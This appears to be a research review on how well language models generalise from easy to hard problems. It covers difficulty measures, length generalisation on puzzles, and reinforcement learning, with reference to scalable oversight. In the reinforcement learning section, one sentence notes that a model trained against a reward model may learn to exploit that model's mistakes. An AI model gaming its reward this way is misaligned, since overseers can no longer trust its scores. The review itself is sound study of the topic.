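One of the ARC questions that models found hardest comes from a third-grade test and is about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The ball speeds up, but Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got this wrong. A postgraduate-level question about a technique for depositing thin films was among the easiest for models.

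To see how common such cases are, Kordi and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the same items. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The highest correlations with model difficulty were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8k. Neither measure was reliable across datasets. In MATH, the correlation with the number of steps was −0.08, and in MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be slightly easier for models (−0.28). School grade and expert ratings were only weakly related to model difficulty.

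Some of this weakness comes from the data and the human measures rather than from differences between models and people. The MATH questions all came from the dataset's hardest level, which leaves less variation in difficulty for any measure to detect. The human measures are also crude, and in the study by Hase and colleagues they correlated poorly even with one another, so they could hardly all correlate well with any other measure.

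Agreement is better in studies where people directly judge which of two questions is harder. Ding and colleagues collected such judgements for Easy2Hard-Bench, which has six datasets. Three have difficulty ratings based on human results (maths competitions, programming contests and chess puzzles), and three have ratings based on the results of models on the same leaderboard. For the model-rated datasets, the ratings matched the majority judgement of five people on 94% of pairs from GSM8k, 74% from ARC and 73% from Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. But Ding and colleagues had searched for the subset of models whose rankings came closest to the human judgements, which partly explains the agreement. Many participants also said they found it hard to rank the ARC and Winogrande pairs.

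Model-based difficulty rankings depend heavily on which models are used. *RankLLM* (2026) compared such rankings with the consensus of 20 people on 70 pairs of questions. Rankings from a pool of models of many sizes matched the human consensus on 90% of pairs, while rankings from pools of similar-sized models matched it on only 39% to 64%. There is therefore no single "model difficulty" to compare with human difficulty, and a study that infers it from a few models of one size may mostly measure what is peculiar to models of that size.

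### The smallest model that gets it right

Burns and colleagues used model size to define difficulty. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on correct labels and tested them on questions they had not trained on. A question's difficulty was the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly along with every larger model. For example, if only the second-smallest of four models got a question wrong, the question's difficulty was the size of the third-smallest.

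They then trained models only on questions up to a chosen difficulty, with correct labels and the same number of questions each time. Including harder questions generally raised accuracy. Small models' accuracy rose at first and then fell, usually once the training questions became too hard for the model to fit. Large models often performed well even when trained only on easy questions.

This is some evidence that scale helps, because the large models depended less on hard training data. It is weak evidence about hard questions in particular, since the test set included questions of every difficulty. Burns and colleagues also gave no summary figure for how the benefit changed with model size.

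Guessing can also make hard questions look easy. The tasks had only two possible answers, so a small model would get half of its guesses right. Suppose the smallest model knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. It gets 80% right, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. Many of the questions it guessed correctly will count as easy, because the larger models know the answers. An "easy" training set would then contain a fair number of hard questions, making training on easy questions look more effective than it is. With thousands of models, as on the leaderboard, this luck mostly averages out.

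### Why the two fine-tuning studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated generalisation, partly because they judged difficulty by human standards. This is plausible. If school grade has little to do with what models find hard, third- to fifth-grade questions include some at every level of model difficulty. Training on them is then close to training on a mixture of easy and hard questions, so the model never has to generalise across a wide gap in model difficulty.

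But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also split questions by a model-based measure of difficulty, and easy data still recovered most of the supervision gap. Ding and colleagues used difficulty ratings based on students' results for competition maths, and found that gains were concentrated on problems close in difficulty to the training problems. The table compares the main experiments.

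| Experiment | Difficulty | Starting model | Training data | Effect on harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Human and model | Mainly Llama-2 70B, no instruction training | 8–10 examples in a prompt, or 160 for fine-tuning | Most of the benefit of hard data |
| Ding and colleagues, competition maths | Human | GPT-3.5-Turbo, instruction-tuned | About 425 problems | Gains mainly near the training difficulty |
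| Burns and colleagues, chess | Human | GPT-4 family, no instruction training | Usually 50,000 puzzles | No gain on the hardest |
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | Model | GPT-4 family, no instruction training | Equal-sized sets of questions | Large models often did well (all difficulties tested together) |
| Kordi and colleagues | Model | Qwen and Llama, 1B–14B, instruction-tuned | 76–1,203 questions | Small gains, sometimes losses |

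The amount of training, already a likely reason for the poor chess result, helps somewhat to separate the good results from the bad ones, while the definition of difficulty does not. Hase and colleagues generally made about 12 updates to a small set of added weights when they fine-tuned on 160 questions. By comparison, five passes through an MMLU-Pro bin, at eight questions per update, come to about 750 updates to the whole model.

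*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) varied the quantity and difficulty of training data together, and its results support this explanation. Removing the hard examples improved performance when there was little data but worsened it when there was more, at which point removing the easy examples started to help. The best difficulty to train on therefore rises with the amount of data, so easy data should look best when training on only 10 or 160 questions.

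The training method may matter as well as the amount. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 simpler planning problems improved on harder ones under every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method that Kordi and colleagues used.

The baselines differ too. Hase and colleagues measured the supervision gap recovered, while Kordi and colleagues tested whether training on one bin improved on zero-shot performance. Kordi and colleagues did not train and test on the same bin, so their results lack the hard-to-hard score needed to calculate the gap recovered. On ARC, almost no training helped, so easy data was about as useful as hard data. This is consistent with the 96% recovery that Hase and colleagues reported on ARC, but it makes that percentage less impressive.

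Instruction training probably explains why there was so little to gain. The developers of the Qwen and Llama models had already trained them to answer questions, and learning to do that is much of what a newly pretrained model gets from a few easy examples. On MATH, fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse than zero-shot, so Kordi and colleagues had to replace them with correct solutions written by a Qwen or Llama model before running the experiment. Llama-2, by contrast, gained more than 50 points on GSM8k from eight examples. Models in use today are closer to the instruction-tuned kind, so their developers may not see such large gains from easy examples.

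Small bins make the results on some datasets less reliable. With 76 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, and Kordi and colleagues trained with only one random seed. They left two other datasets, with fewer than 55 questions per bin, out of the main results because the models did not appear to learn the tasks. MuSR's bins are not much bigger. But small bins can't explain the results on MMLU-Pro, where each bin has over 1,200 questions and the standard error is about 1.4 points. The MMLU-Pro results are the best evidence that the disagreement is real, especially since MMLU-Pro covers similar material to the MMLU questions that Hase and colleagues used.

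The limit of 14 billion parameters is a weaker explanation, because even the smallest Llama-2 model recovered nearly all of the supervision gap on MMLU. Mallen and Belrose do suggest, however, that larger models may need fewer labels.

Sorting questions by how often models get them wrong could also create the pattern by itself. When thousands of models get a multiple-choice question wrong, it is often because one of the wrong answers looks right, as with the rolling ball. A model trained only on such questions may learn to avoid the answer that looks obvious, which would help on other hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Training on easy questions would teach it to choose that answer. These habits would produce gains near the training difficulty and losses far from it, even if the model learnt nothing about science or maths. None of these studies tested this explanation. Researchers could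 test it by checking whether the losses shrink on questions where models' wrong answers are spread evenly over the options.

### Whether the two kinds of difficulty converge with scale

As models improve, what they find difficult may become closer to what people find difficult, but the evidence is mixed and the correlations are modest. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared what people and models missed in Spelling Bee, a *New York Times* word puzzle, using results from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. The correlation was 0.28 to 0.30 for four Qwen models of different sizes, with no real trend by size, and a little over 0.4 for two commercial models, Claude Haiku and GPT-5-mini.

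*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that process images and text. Within each task, the questions that larger models found hard matched those that children found hard slightly better, but the correlations stayed small. Children did relatively better than models at addition and worse at fractions. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on deliberately obscured computer code. Reasoning models tended somewhat to fail where people did, with average correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30, while ordinary instruction-tuned models and models specialised for code showed no significant correlation with people.

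Models are also poor at predicting what people will find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested how well models estimate the difficulty of exam questions for students. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models' estimates agreed with one another more than with the students' real results.

A model's activations contain much more information about how difficult humans find a problem than its answers do. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict difficulty ratings from Easy2Hard-Bench. The best probes reached a correlation of 0.88 for competition maths and 0.81 for programming contests, where the ratings are based on human results. The best correlation for GSM8k, where the ratings are based on models' results, was 0.58.

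To measure the effect of size, they fitted a curve to the shortfall from a perfect correlation:

1 − correlation = C × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters, C is a constant, and a larger α means faster improvement with size. The values of α were 0.066 for programming, 0.045 for competition maths and 0.020 for GSM8k, so a model with ten times as many parameters would have a shortfall about 14%, 10% and 5% smaller, respectively. These improvements are slow, and the fit was loose. Size explained 40% of the variation for competition maths and 12% for GSM8k.

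Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty, but they used different questions for the two kinds of rating. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used the same competition questions for both. Probes predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64.

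The high figures for human difficulty are less striking given that a simple method using only the words in each question, and no language model, reached 0.72 to 0.74. The questions come from competitions at different levels, from middle school upwards, so their style and vocabulary probably reveal a good deal about their difficulty.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that human difficulty matched model difficulty less closely when a model reasoned for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, the correlation between human difficulty and the probe's estimate of model difficulty fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.45 at the highest. Some of this fall may be noise, because they estimated each success rate from only five attempts, and a model that solves nearly every question leaves few failures to show which ones it finds hard.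 But if the trend is real, the correlation will fall further as models spend more computation on each answer.

### The difficulty that limits supervision

Model difficulty is the natural measure for someone choosing training data to raise a benchmark score. Kordi and colleagues go further and say that human measures of difficulty are poorly suited to studying language models. This is wrong for scalable oversight, which is limited by what people can label correctly. If a nine-year-old can answer a question, people can supervise models on it even when every model fails it.

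School grade levels and chess ratings are also imperfect measures of this limit, because they describe how hard it is to find an answer, while a labeller may only have to recognise a correct one. Hase and colleagues list several things that make labelling hard, including the need for specialist training, the time it takes and disagreement between equally qualified people. Few datasets record any of these for each question.

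A question's difficulty for models still matters, because it affects how far training on it generalises. If the results of Kordi and colleagues hold for larger models, a developer should not train only on questions that are easy for both people and models. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models have a low correlation, so there are many questions that people can label reliably and models get wrong, and a developer can include them at little extra cost.

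Nobody has tested whether training on questions that are easy for people but hard for models helps with questions that are hard for both, where oversight is most needed. Researchers could run a small version of this experiment with the ARC data. They would train one model on the third-grade questions that models find hardest and another on the third-grade questions that models find easiest, then test both on the eighth-grade questions that models find hardest. If the first model did clearly better, people could prepare a model for some questions they can't label by training it on ones they can label but models find hard. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with scale, although the strongest models of 2026 would need much harder questions than these.

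## Algorithmic puzzles that can be made longer or deeper

In puzzles such as adding two numbers or finding the way through a maze, the experimenter sets the difficulty by choosing the number of digits or the size of the maze, so there is no need to argue over what counts as hard. A short program can work out the right answers, and the experimenter can keep everything above a chosen size out of the training data. If a model trained on small instances also solves bigger ones, researchers call this length generalisation, which is one form of easy-to-hard generalisation.

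Suppose a researcher trains a model on adding numbers of up to ten digits and tests it on numbers of eleven or more. There are about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so the model can't memorise them all. If it has learnt the school method (add each column, write down the last digit, carry the rest), it should add twenty-digit numbers about as well as ten-digit ones. If it has learnt a shortcut that only works for up to ten columns, it will answer correctly up to ten digits and fail at eleven.

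Small changes to a puzzle can affect how well models extrapolate. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on every column, because a carry can travel the whole way, as in 99,999 + 1. If the numbers are written backwards, with the units first, each digit of the answer depends on only two digits and a carry, and models extrapolate to longer numbers much more easily.

### Four sizes of LaMDA

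Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of scale in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four of Google's LaMDA language models, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. One task, parity, was to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training strings had 10 to 21 bits and the test strings had up to 40. The other task was to follow a short program that sets variables to true or false and give the final value. Programs had 3 to 8 steps in training and up to 19 in the test.

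The models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on and got much worse at longer ones. A 260-fold increase in parameters made little difference.

A further experiment by Anil and colleagues suggests why. They fixed the strings at 30 bits and varied only the number of 1s, using 10 to 20 in training. Accuracy was 100% inside that range and no better than guessing outside it. The model had apparently learnt to count all the 1s at once and match the total to an answer, which doesn't work for totals it hasn't seen. It could have handled any length by going through the string and switching between "odd" and "even" at each 1.

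Models trained with different settings, such as different learning rates, scored about the same at the trained lengths but very differently at longer ones. A developer who can only check a model's work on easy tasks could therefore miss large differences in how models behave on hard ones.

Fine-tuning on worked steps, with the running parity written out after each bit, also failed. When the input was longer than any in training, the model made mistakes even in the early steps. Prompting with a few worked examples, without fine-tuning, worked much better. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story about people flipping a coin and showed a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few short examples. The model could then track as many as 20 flips with accuracy well above chance.

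They list this kind of prompting as something that improves with scale, but they cite earlier work for that trend, and the prompting results in their main text come from only one size of LaMDA. Their evidence that scale doesn't make fine-tuning work is therefore stronger than their evidence that it helps prompting.

### Tests and theory since then

In newer tests on small models, length generalisation also depends heavily on the task. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine ways of encoding each symbol's position in the input. At least one combination solved 6 of the 16 tasks, but none solved parity or binary addition. The networks could not fit even the training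 data for parity, so they were failing at that task before they were tested on longer inputs.

Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models, with reasoning switched off, on inputs of length up to 128. The models solved only 2 of 17 tasks. Unlike the small networks, they could tell whether a graph contained a particular link, but they failed to say whether a string had more 1s than 0s, which the small networks could do at eight times their training length.

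*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes growing evidence that length generalisation is often unrelated to the scaling laws that predict a model's average error from its size and data. Theorists have instead studied the length of training examples. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, estimate how long examples must be before simplified transformers generalise to longer inputs. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, find that making examples longer can be exponentially more efficient than adding more examples.

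If something similar holds for human labels, a few labels on the hardest problems people can manage may help more than many labels on easy ones. This would weaken Hase and colleagues' argument for buying easy data because it is cheap. However, nobody has shown that the theory applies to tasks with human labels.

### How small errors add up

A model that has learnt the right procedure can still fail on a long problem by making a mistake in one step. If it gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it gets all t steps right with probability p^t. This probability falls to a half at about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps.

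| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks about ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this argument to explain why language models fail at multi-step problems. Without fine-tuning, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got only 55% and 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, where the largest sizes included three digits by three. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training data included all the working.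 Training for far longer, which cost $50,000 for the version without working, did not help.

A collapse that sudden means the model no longer carries out the individual steps reliably, because compounding errors alone would cause only a small drop. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. If a model gets 99% of the smaller problems right and its accuracy per step stays the same, it should get about 98% of the larger ones right.

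Dziri and colleagues found other signs that the models were matching patterns instead of following the procedure. Correct answers were more common when parts of the same working had appeared in training. In one test on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are permanent. Dziri and colleagues allow for recovery in a more general version. If a model goes wrong with probability ε at each step and gets back on track with probability c, its chance of being right after many steps settles at c / (c + ε) instead of zero. With ε at 1% and c at 9%, this limit is 90%. They assume that c is tiny, because a wrong intermediate number rarely leads to the right answer by luck. This is reasonable unless the model checks its work.

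In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models of different sizes handle long tasks, using Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then asked it to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Even so, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell below 50% within 15 turns.

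Part of the trouble was that earlier errors made later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the conversation, the models made more mistakes of their own, even those with over 200 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they wrote out their reasoning at each turn.

Written reasoning also mattered far more than model size for how many additions a model could do in one go. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could do no more than six without it. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 2,176 at 80% accuracy, which implies about one uncorrected error per ten thousand steps.

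These models were given only a few examples in the prompt and were not trained on short versions of the task, so the results mostly reflect how reliably they carry out each step. They do show that a modest improvement on single steps from scale can become a large one over a long solution, provided the model can still carry out the steps as the solution gets longer.

### Networks that can run for longer

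An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same number of successive steps on a large maze as on a small one. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) instead used recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can repeat it more often on harder problems without any new parameters. After training on 9×9 mazes with 20 repeats, these networks solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes. With five more repeats, they solved over 70%.

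Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether depth alone could replace recurrence. They trained networks on 32-bit strings to compute the parity of the bits up to each position. Recurrent networks got more than 90% of longer strings right when they ran for more iterations. Non-recurrent networks with up to 528 layers fitted the training data well, but the best scored 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and the deepest networks were not the best. This is some of the clearest evidence that a network's design can matter more than its size.

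The early recurrent networks often reached the right answer and then lost it as they kept running, a flaw called overthinking. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) addressed this with two changes. They fed the original problem back in at every repeat, so that the network always had access to it. During training, they also ran the network for a random number of repeats and then trained it to improve on the result, which pushed it towards steps that are useful at any stage.

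The new networks settled on an answer and kept it. When Bansal and colleagues replaced a network's partial solution with one for a different maze, the network recovered and solved the maze it had been given. In the formula above, c is high, so errors don't accumulate. After training on 9×9 mazes, the networks solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

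*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) adds a little random noise to the exact solution that a network is normally trained to match. It trains a second network, the critic, to distinguish these noisy solutions from the first network's outputs. The first network learns both to give the right answer and to get a high score from the critic. On 31×31 mazes, DART averaged 99.9%, compared with 73.9% for standard training, where one run almost solved the task and another got stuck at about 48%.

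DART improves reliability more than range, because Bansal and colleagues had already reached 97% on much larger mazes. But when Tran and colleagues tried that earlier style of training, it averaged only 75% on 31×31 mazes, so these results seem to depend a good deal on training details. A much simpler method, which gives every wrong answer a small share of the target, reached 98% on the mazes but did badly on chess.

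### Models that label their own harder problems

Ordinary transformers can also learn to solve problems far beyond their first training data if the difficulty increases gradually. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, relied on the fact that a model is often right on problems slightly harder than those it has seen. They trained a 14-million-parameter transformer on reversed additions of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 additions of 17 digits, and they trained it on its own answers. They repeated this with 18 digits, and so on.

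On harder puzzles, the model's mistakes went into the next round's training data, caused more mistakes and eventually ruined the model. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. They prevented it by filtering the model's answers without checking them against the correct answers. One filter removed suspiciously short answers, since the models tended to leave out digits or steps. The other kept only answers on which most or all of several separately trained models agreed. On five-digit by six-digit multiplication, single models were right 31% of the time, while answers shared by at least four of five models were right 93% of the time.

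Voting would not remove an error that all the models share. The method also needs problems that get harder in small, known steps, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to supply outside puzzles.

The table gives the range that each method reached.

| Method | Puzzle | Largest in training with correct answers | Size reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Maze | 9×9 | 13×13 | Over 70% |
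| Recurrent network with the problem fed back in | Maze | 9×9 | 59×59 | 97% |
| Recurrent network with the problem fed back in | Parity at each position | 32 bits | 512 bits | 97% |
| DART | Maze | 9×9 | 31×31 | 99.9% |
| Self-labelling | Reversed addition | 16 digits | 100 digits | Nearly 100% |
| Self-labelling with filters | Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 70 digits | Over 98% |
| Self-labelling with filters | Multiplication | 5×5 digits | 10×10 digits | 100% |

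These networks are all tiny compared with language models. They extrapolated because of their design, their training or the extra computation they could use on each problem, whereas increasing LaMDA's scale did not help it extrapolate.

Scale may still make such methods work better. Lee and colleagues repeated the reversed-addition experiment with pretrained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The larger Llama extrapolated further in each round, and both improved faster than the 14-million-parameter model. But the 14-million-parameter model had no pretraining, so only the comparison between the two Llamas on this one puzzle isolates the effect of size.

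### Puzzles and prior knowledge

Llama-2 probably already knew some college physics, which easy examples could bring out. A network trained from scratch on small mazes has no such earlier knowledge, so failure to extrapolate on a puzzle is weak evidence about what easy examples can do for a pretrained model.

Pretraining alone doesn't remove the problem, since LaMDA was pretrained and still failed. Success on longer problems seems to depend on whether the model can already do the task. LaMDA handled the coin flips well from a prompt, and Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning it with worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy on long problems too. The same training did not carry over to longer programs on the variable task, which LaMDA had handled badly from a prompt. They hypothesise that the model had to learn a new skill for the variable task, and that skills learnt by fine-tuning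 extrapolate poorly.

The most impressive results are on puzzles such as mazes and sums, where a bigger problem needs more of the same steps. Gains were much smaller where hard problems need something else. On chess puzzles rated harder than those in training, Bansal and colleagues gained about 4 percentage points from their changes. DART raised the best accuracy from 81% to 85% on chess, and from 32% to 38% on Sudoku grids with half the cells blank, after training on grids with a fifth blank. Tran and colleagues think that such problems require a model to explore alternatives, check them and backtrack, and that better training targets don't teach it to do this.

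Many tasks that people struggle to supervise are hard both because they take many steps and because they require knowledge that the easy examples don't contain. Checking a very long proof is mostly a matter of repeating familiar steps without a mistake, and the puzzle results are encouraging for this kind of difficulty, at least for models that can reason at length and recover from mistakes. Judging whether a research plan is good takes new knowledge, which a model can't get by repeating what it learnt from the easy examples.

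## Reinforcement learning on easy problems

Developers can train language models by trial and error on puzzles and many maths problems, because a program can check the answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring solutions more likely. People need to supply only the answers, not worked solutions. Where no program can check the answers, a reward model can score them instead, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. However, the model being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

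Many recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO compares each solution with the others that the model wrote for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

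If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

So the model learns most from problems that it solves some of the time. These problems differ from model to model, and they get harder as a model improves.

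### How far the gains extend

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports one of the more encouraging results. Models had to work out the shortest time in which someone could finish a job, such as making a salad, when some steps can happen at once. They were trained on simple plans, in which the steps and the links between them totalled at most 14. Across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, GRPO improved performance on more complex plans more than any other method tested, though accuracy still fell as plans got more complex.

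Models may improve on harder plans because they practise reasoning, whether through reinforcement learning or another method. The two supervised methods that trained models on written reasoning also helped. Plain supervised fine-tuning, which trained them on final answers alone, was the only method that did not help.

The Rubik's Cube gives a clearer measure of distance, because cubes scrambled with more turns are harder to solve. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2×2 cubes. When trained on three-turn scrambles, the model solved 58% of four-turn scrambles and 45% of five-turn ones. When trained on one-turn scrambles, it solved 33% of two-turn scrambles but only 12% of five-turn ones.

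On three-turn scrambles, the model scored 4% before training, 43% after training on two-turn scrambles and 90% after training on three-turn ones. By a rough estimate, the two-turn training therefore recovered (43 − 4) / (90 − 4), or about 45%, of the supervision gap. Training on one-turn scrambles recovered about 31%. Both figures are well below the 70 to 100% that Hase and colleagues reported for school and college questions, perhaps because the model had little existing knowledge of the puzzle for training to bring out. Before reinforcement learning, the model also learnt to imitate solutions from tiny networks that had mastered the cube. Without that step, reinforcement learning on three-turn scrambles raised its score to only 14%.

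Logic problems allow tests much further beyond the training difficulty. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 a list of facts and rules, such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and four possible conclusions, only one of which followed. The depth of a problem is the number of inferences the model has to chain together. The researchers trained separate models on problems up to different maximum depths and tested them on deeper ones. Models trained on deeper problems could solve deeper test problems, but at about three times their training depth, even those trained up to depth 12 or 14 did no better than guessing.

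This is close to a direct measurement of reach, the gap in difficulty that a model can bridge. It suggests that reach is a multiple of the training depth, not a fixed number of extra steps. If so, people could extend it by labelling somewhat harder problems. But the factor of three comes from one model size on one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show whether larger models reach further.

### When easy training fails

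*Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe et al., 2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on only 100 to 500 problems and got much worse results. Its three tasks were counting the numbers that meet a list of conditions, answering questions about graphs (networks of points and links), and tracking objects as they move and turn on a grid. It counted a problem as easy if at least two thirds of a panel of ten models solved it.

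On the counting task, models trained on easy problems did well on easy questions but failed on harder ones. Training on 100 easy problems reduced accuracy over the whole test from 31% to 22%. Training on 500 raised it to 44%, the same as training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty. On the graph task, neither easy nor mixed training helped much on harder questions. Transfer was good only on the grid task, where easy training raised accuracy from 26% to between 50% and 57%, about as high as mixed training did. The claim in the paper's abstract that models trained on easier tasks can generalise to harder ones fits the grid results but not the other two.

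The graph result may reflect the length of the responses more than the difficulty of the reasoning. Bauer and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens during training, and in most cases the program could not extract a usable answer, often because the model had reached that limit. A model that can't finish its responses to large problems can't learn much from them or show what it has learnt from small ones. Bauer and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and the collapse with 100 easy counting problems came from an unstable training run.

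Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found a similar asymmetry in competition maths. They trained five models, one on each difficulty level of the MATH dataset. Those trained on harder levels also did well on easier ones, while those trained on easier levels struggled with harder ones. The study mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The size of this difference is uncertain. Chen and colleagues compared each model with one trained on the test problems themselves. That model could have memorised some of the answers, which may explain part of the gap. They also tested the models on equal numbers of new problems from each level, and the models trained on levels 4 and 5 again did best. However, they used the same test to choose which saved version of each model to report, which tends to inflate all the scores.

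### Why a model needs some simple examples

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified case that training only on hard problems can also fail. The task has two separate chains, each with n points linked in order by arrows. The model starts at a point on one chain and has to name the last point of that chain. It can move one point at a time and is rewarded only if it finishes at the correct end. An example is simple if the starting point is near the end.

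They proved two results about a one-layer transformer that begins with a slight preference for following the arrows:

- If a fixed share of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to follow the arrows from any starting point. The time this takes grows roughly with the square of n.
- If every example starts far from the end, by at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length, the model's behaviour barely changes even after a training time that grows exponentially with n.

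This is because an untrained model does not reliably follow the arrows. When it starts one step from the end, a single correct move earns the reward, so training strengthens correct moves. When it starts far away, it will almost certainly jump to the wrong place at some point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Following the arrows slightly more often therefore hardly changes its chance of success. Unlike in the case of eight failures, the model is right about half the time, but its successes are almost entirely luck, so they provide very little information about which moves were good.

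Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the idea on a real language model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. The test problems all had complexity 15, where complexity roughly measures how much reasoning a problem needs. Training only on problems of that complexity gave 52.9% accuracy, while training on an even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture of complexities from 1 to 10, all easier than the test problems, gave 91.6%.

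In a footnote, they add that training only on very simple problems also failed. The theorem doesn't predict this, since it allows every training example to be simple. The reason may be that every step in the chain task is the same, so short chains teach everything that long ones need, whereas the simplest equations don't teach some skills that complicated systems require, such as combining several variables in the right order. For equations, at least, the training problems had to range from simple ones to some fairly close to the target.

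The results on logic problems support training on a range of depths. Wang and colleagues measured how many training steps the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 needed to reach 90% accuracy at a given maximum depth. Doubling that depth multiplied the number of steps by about 5.1 when they trained only on the deepest problems, about 3.2 when they used an even mixture of depths, and about 2.5 when they started with shallow problems and gradually moved to deeper ones.

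### Whether hard examples train best

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) argue that developers with a limited budget should collect the problems their model fails most often. They ranked problems by how often the model solved them before training, then trained it with GRPO on either the easiest or the hardest 10%. They used two tasks, GSM8k and keeping track of seven objects as people swap them. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy on test questions of all difficulties.

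| Model | GSM8k, easiest 10% | GSM8k, hardest 10% | Objects, easiest 10% | Objects, hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 3.5 | 34.2 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 8.3 | 39.4 | 3.2 | 22.4 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 14.9 | 37.3 | 29.6 | 32.8 |

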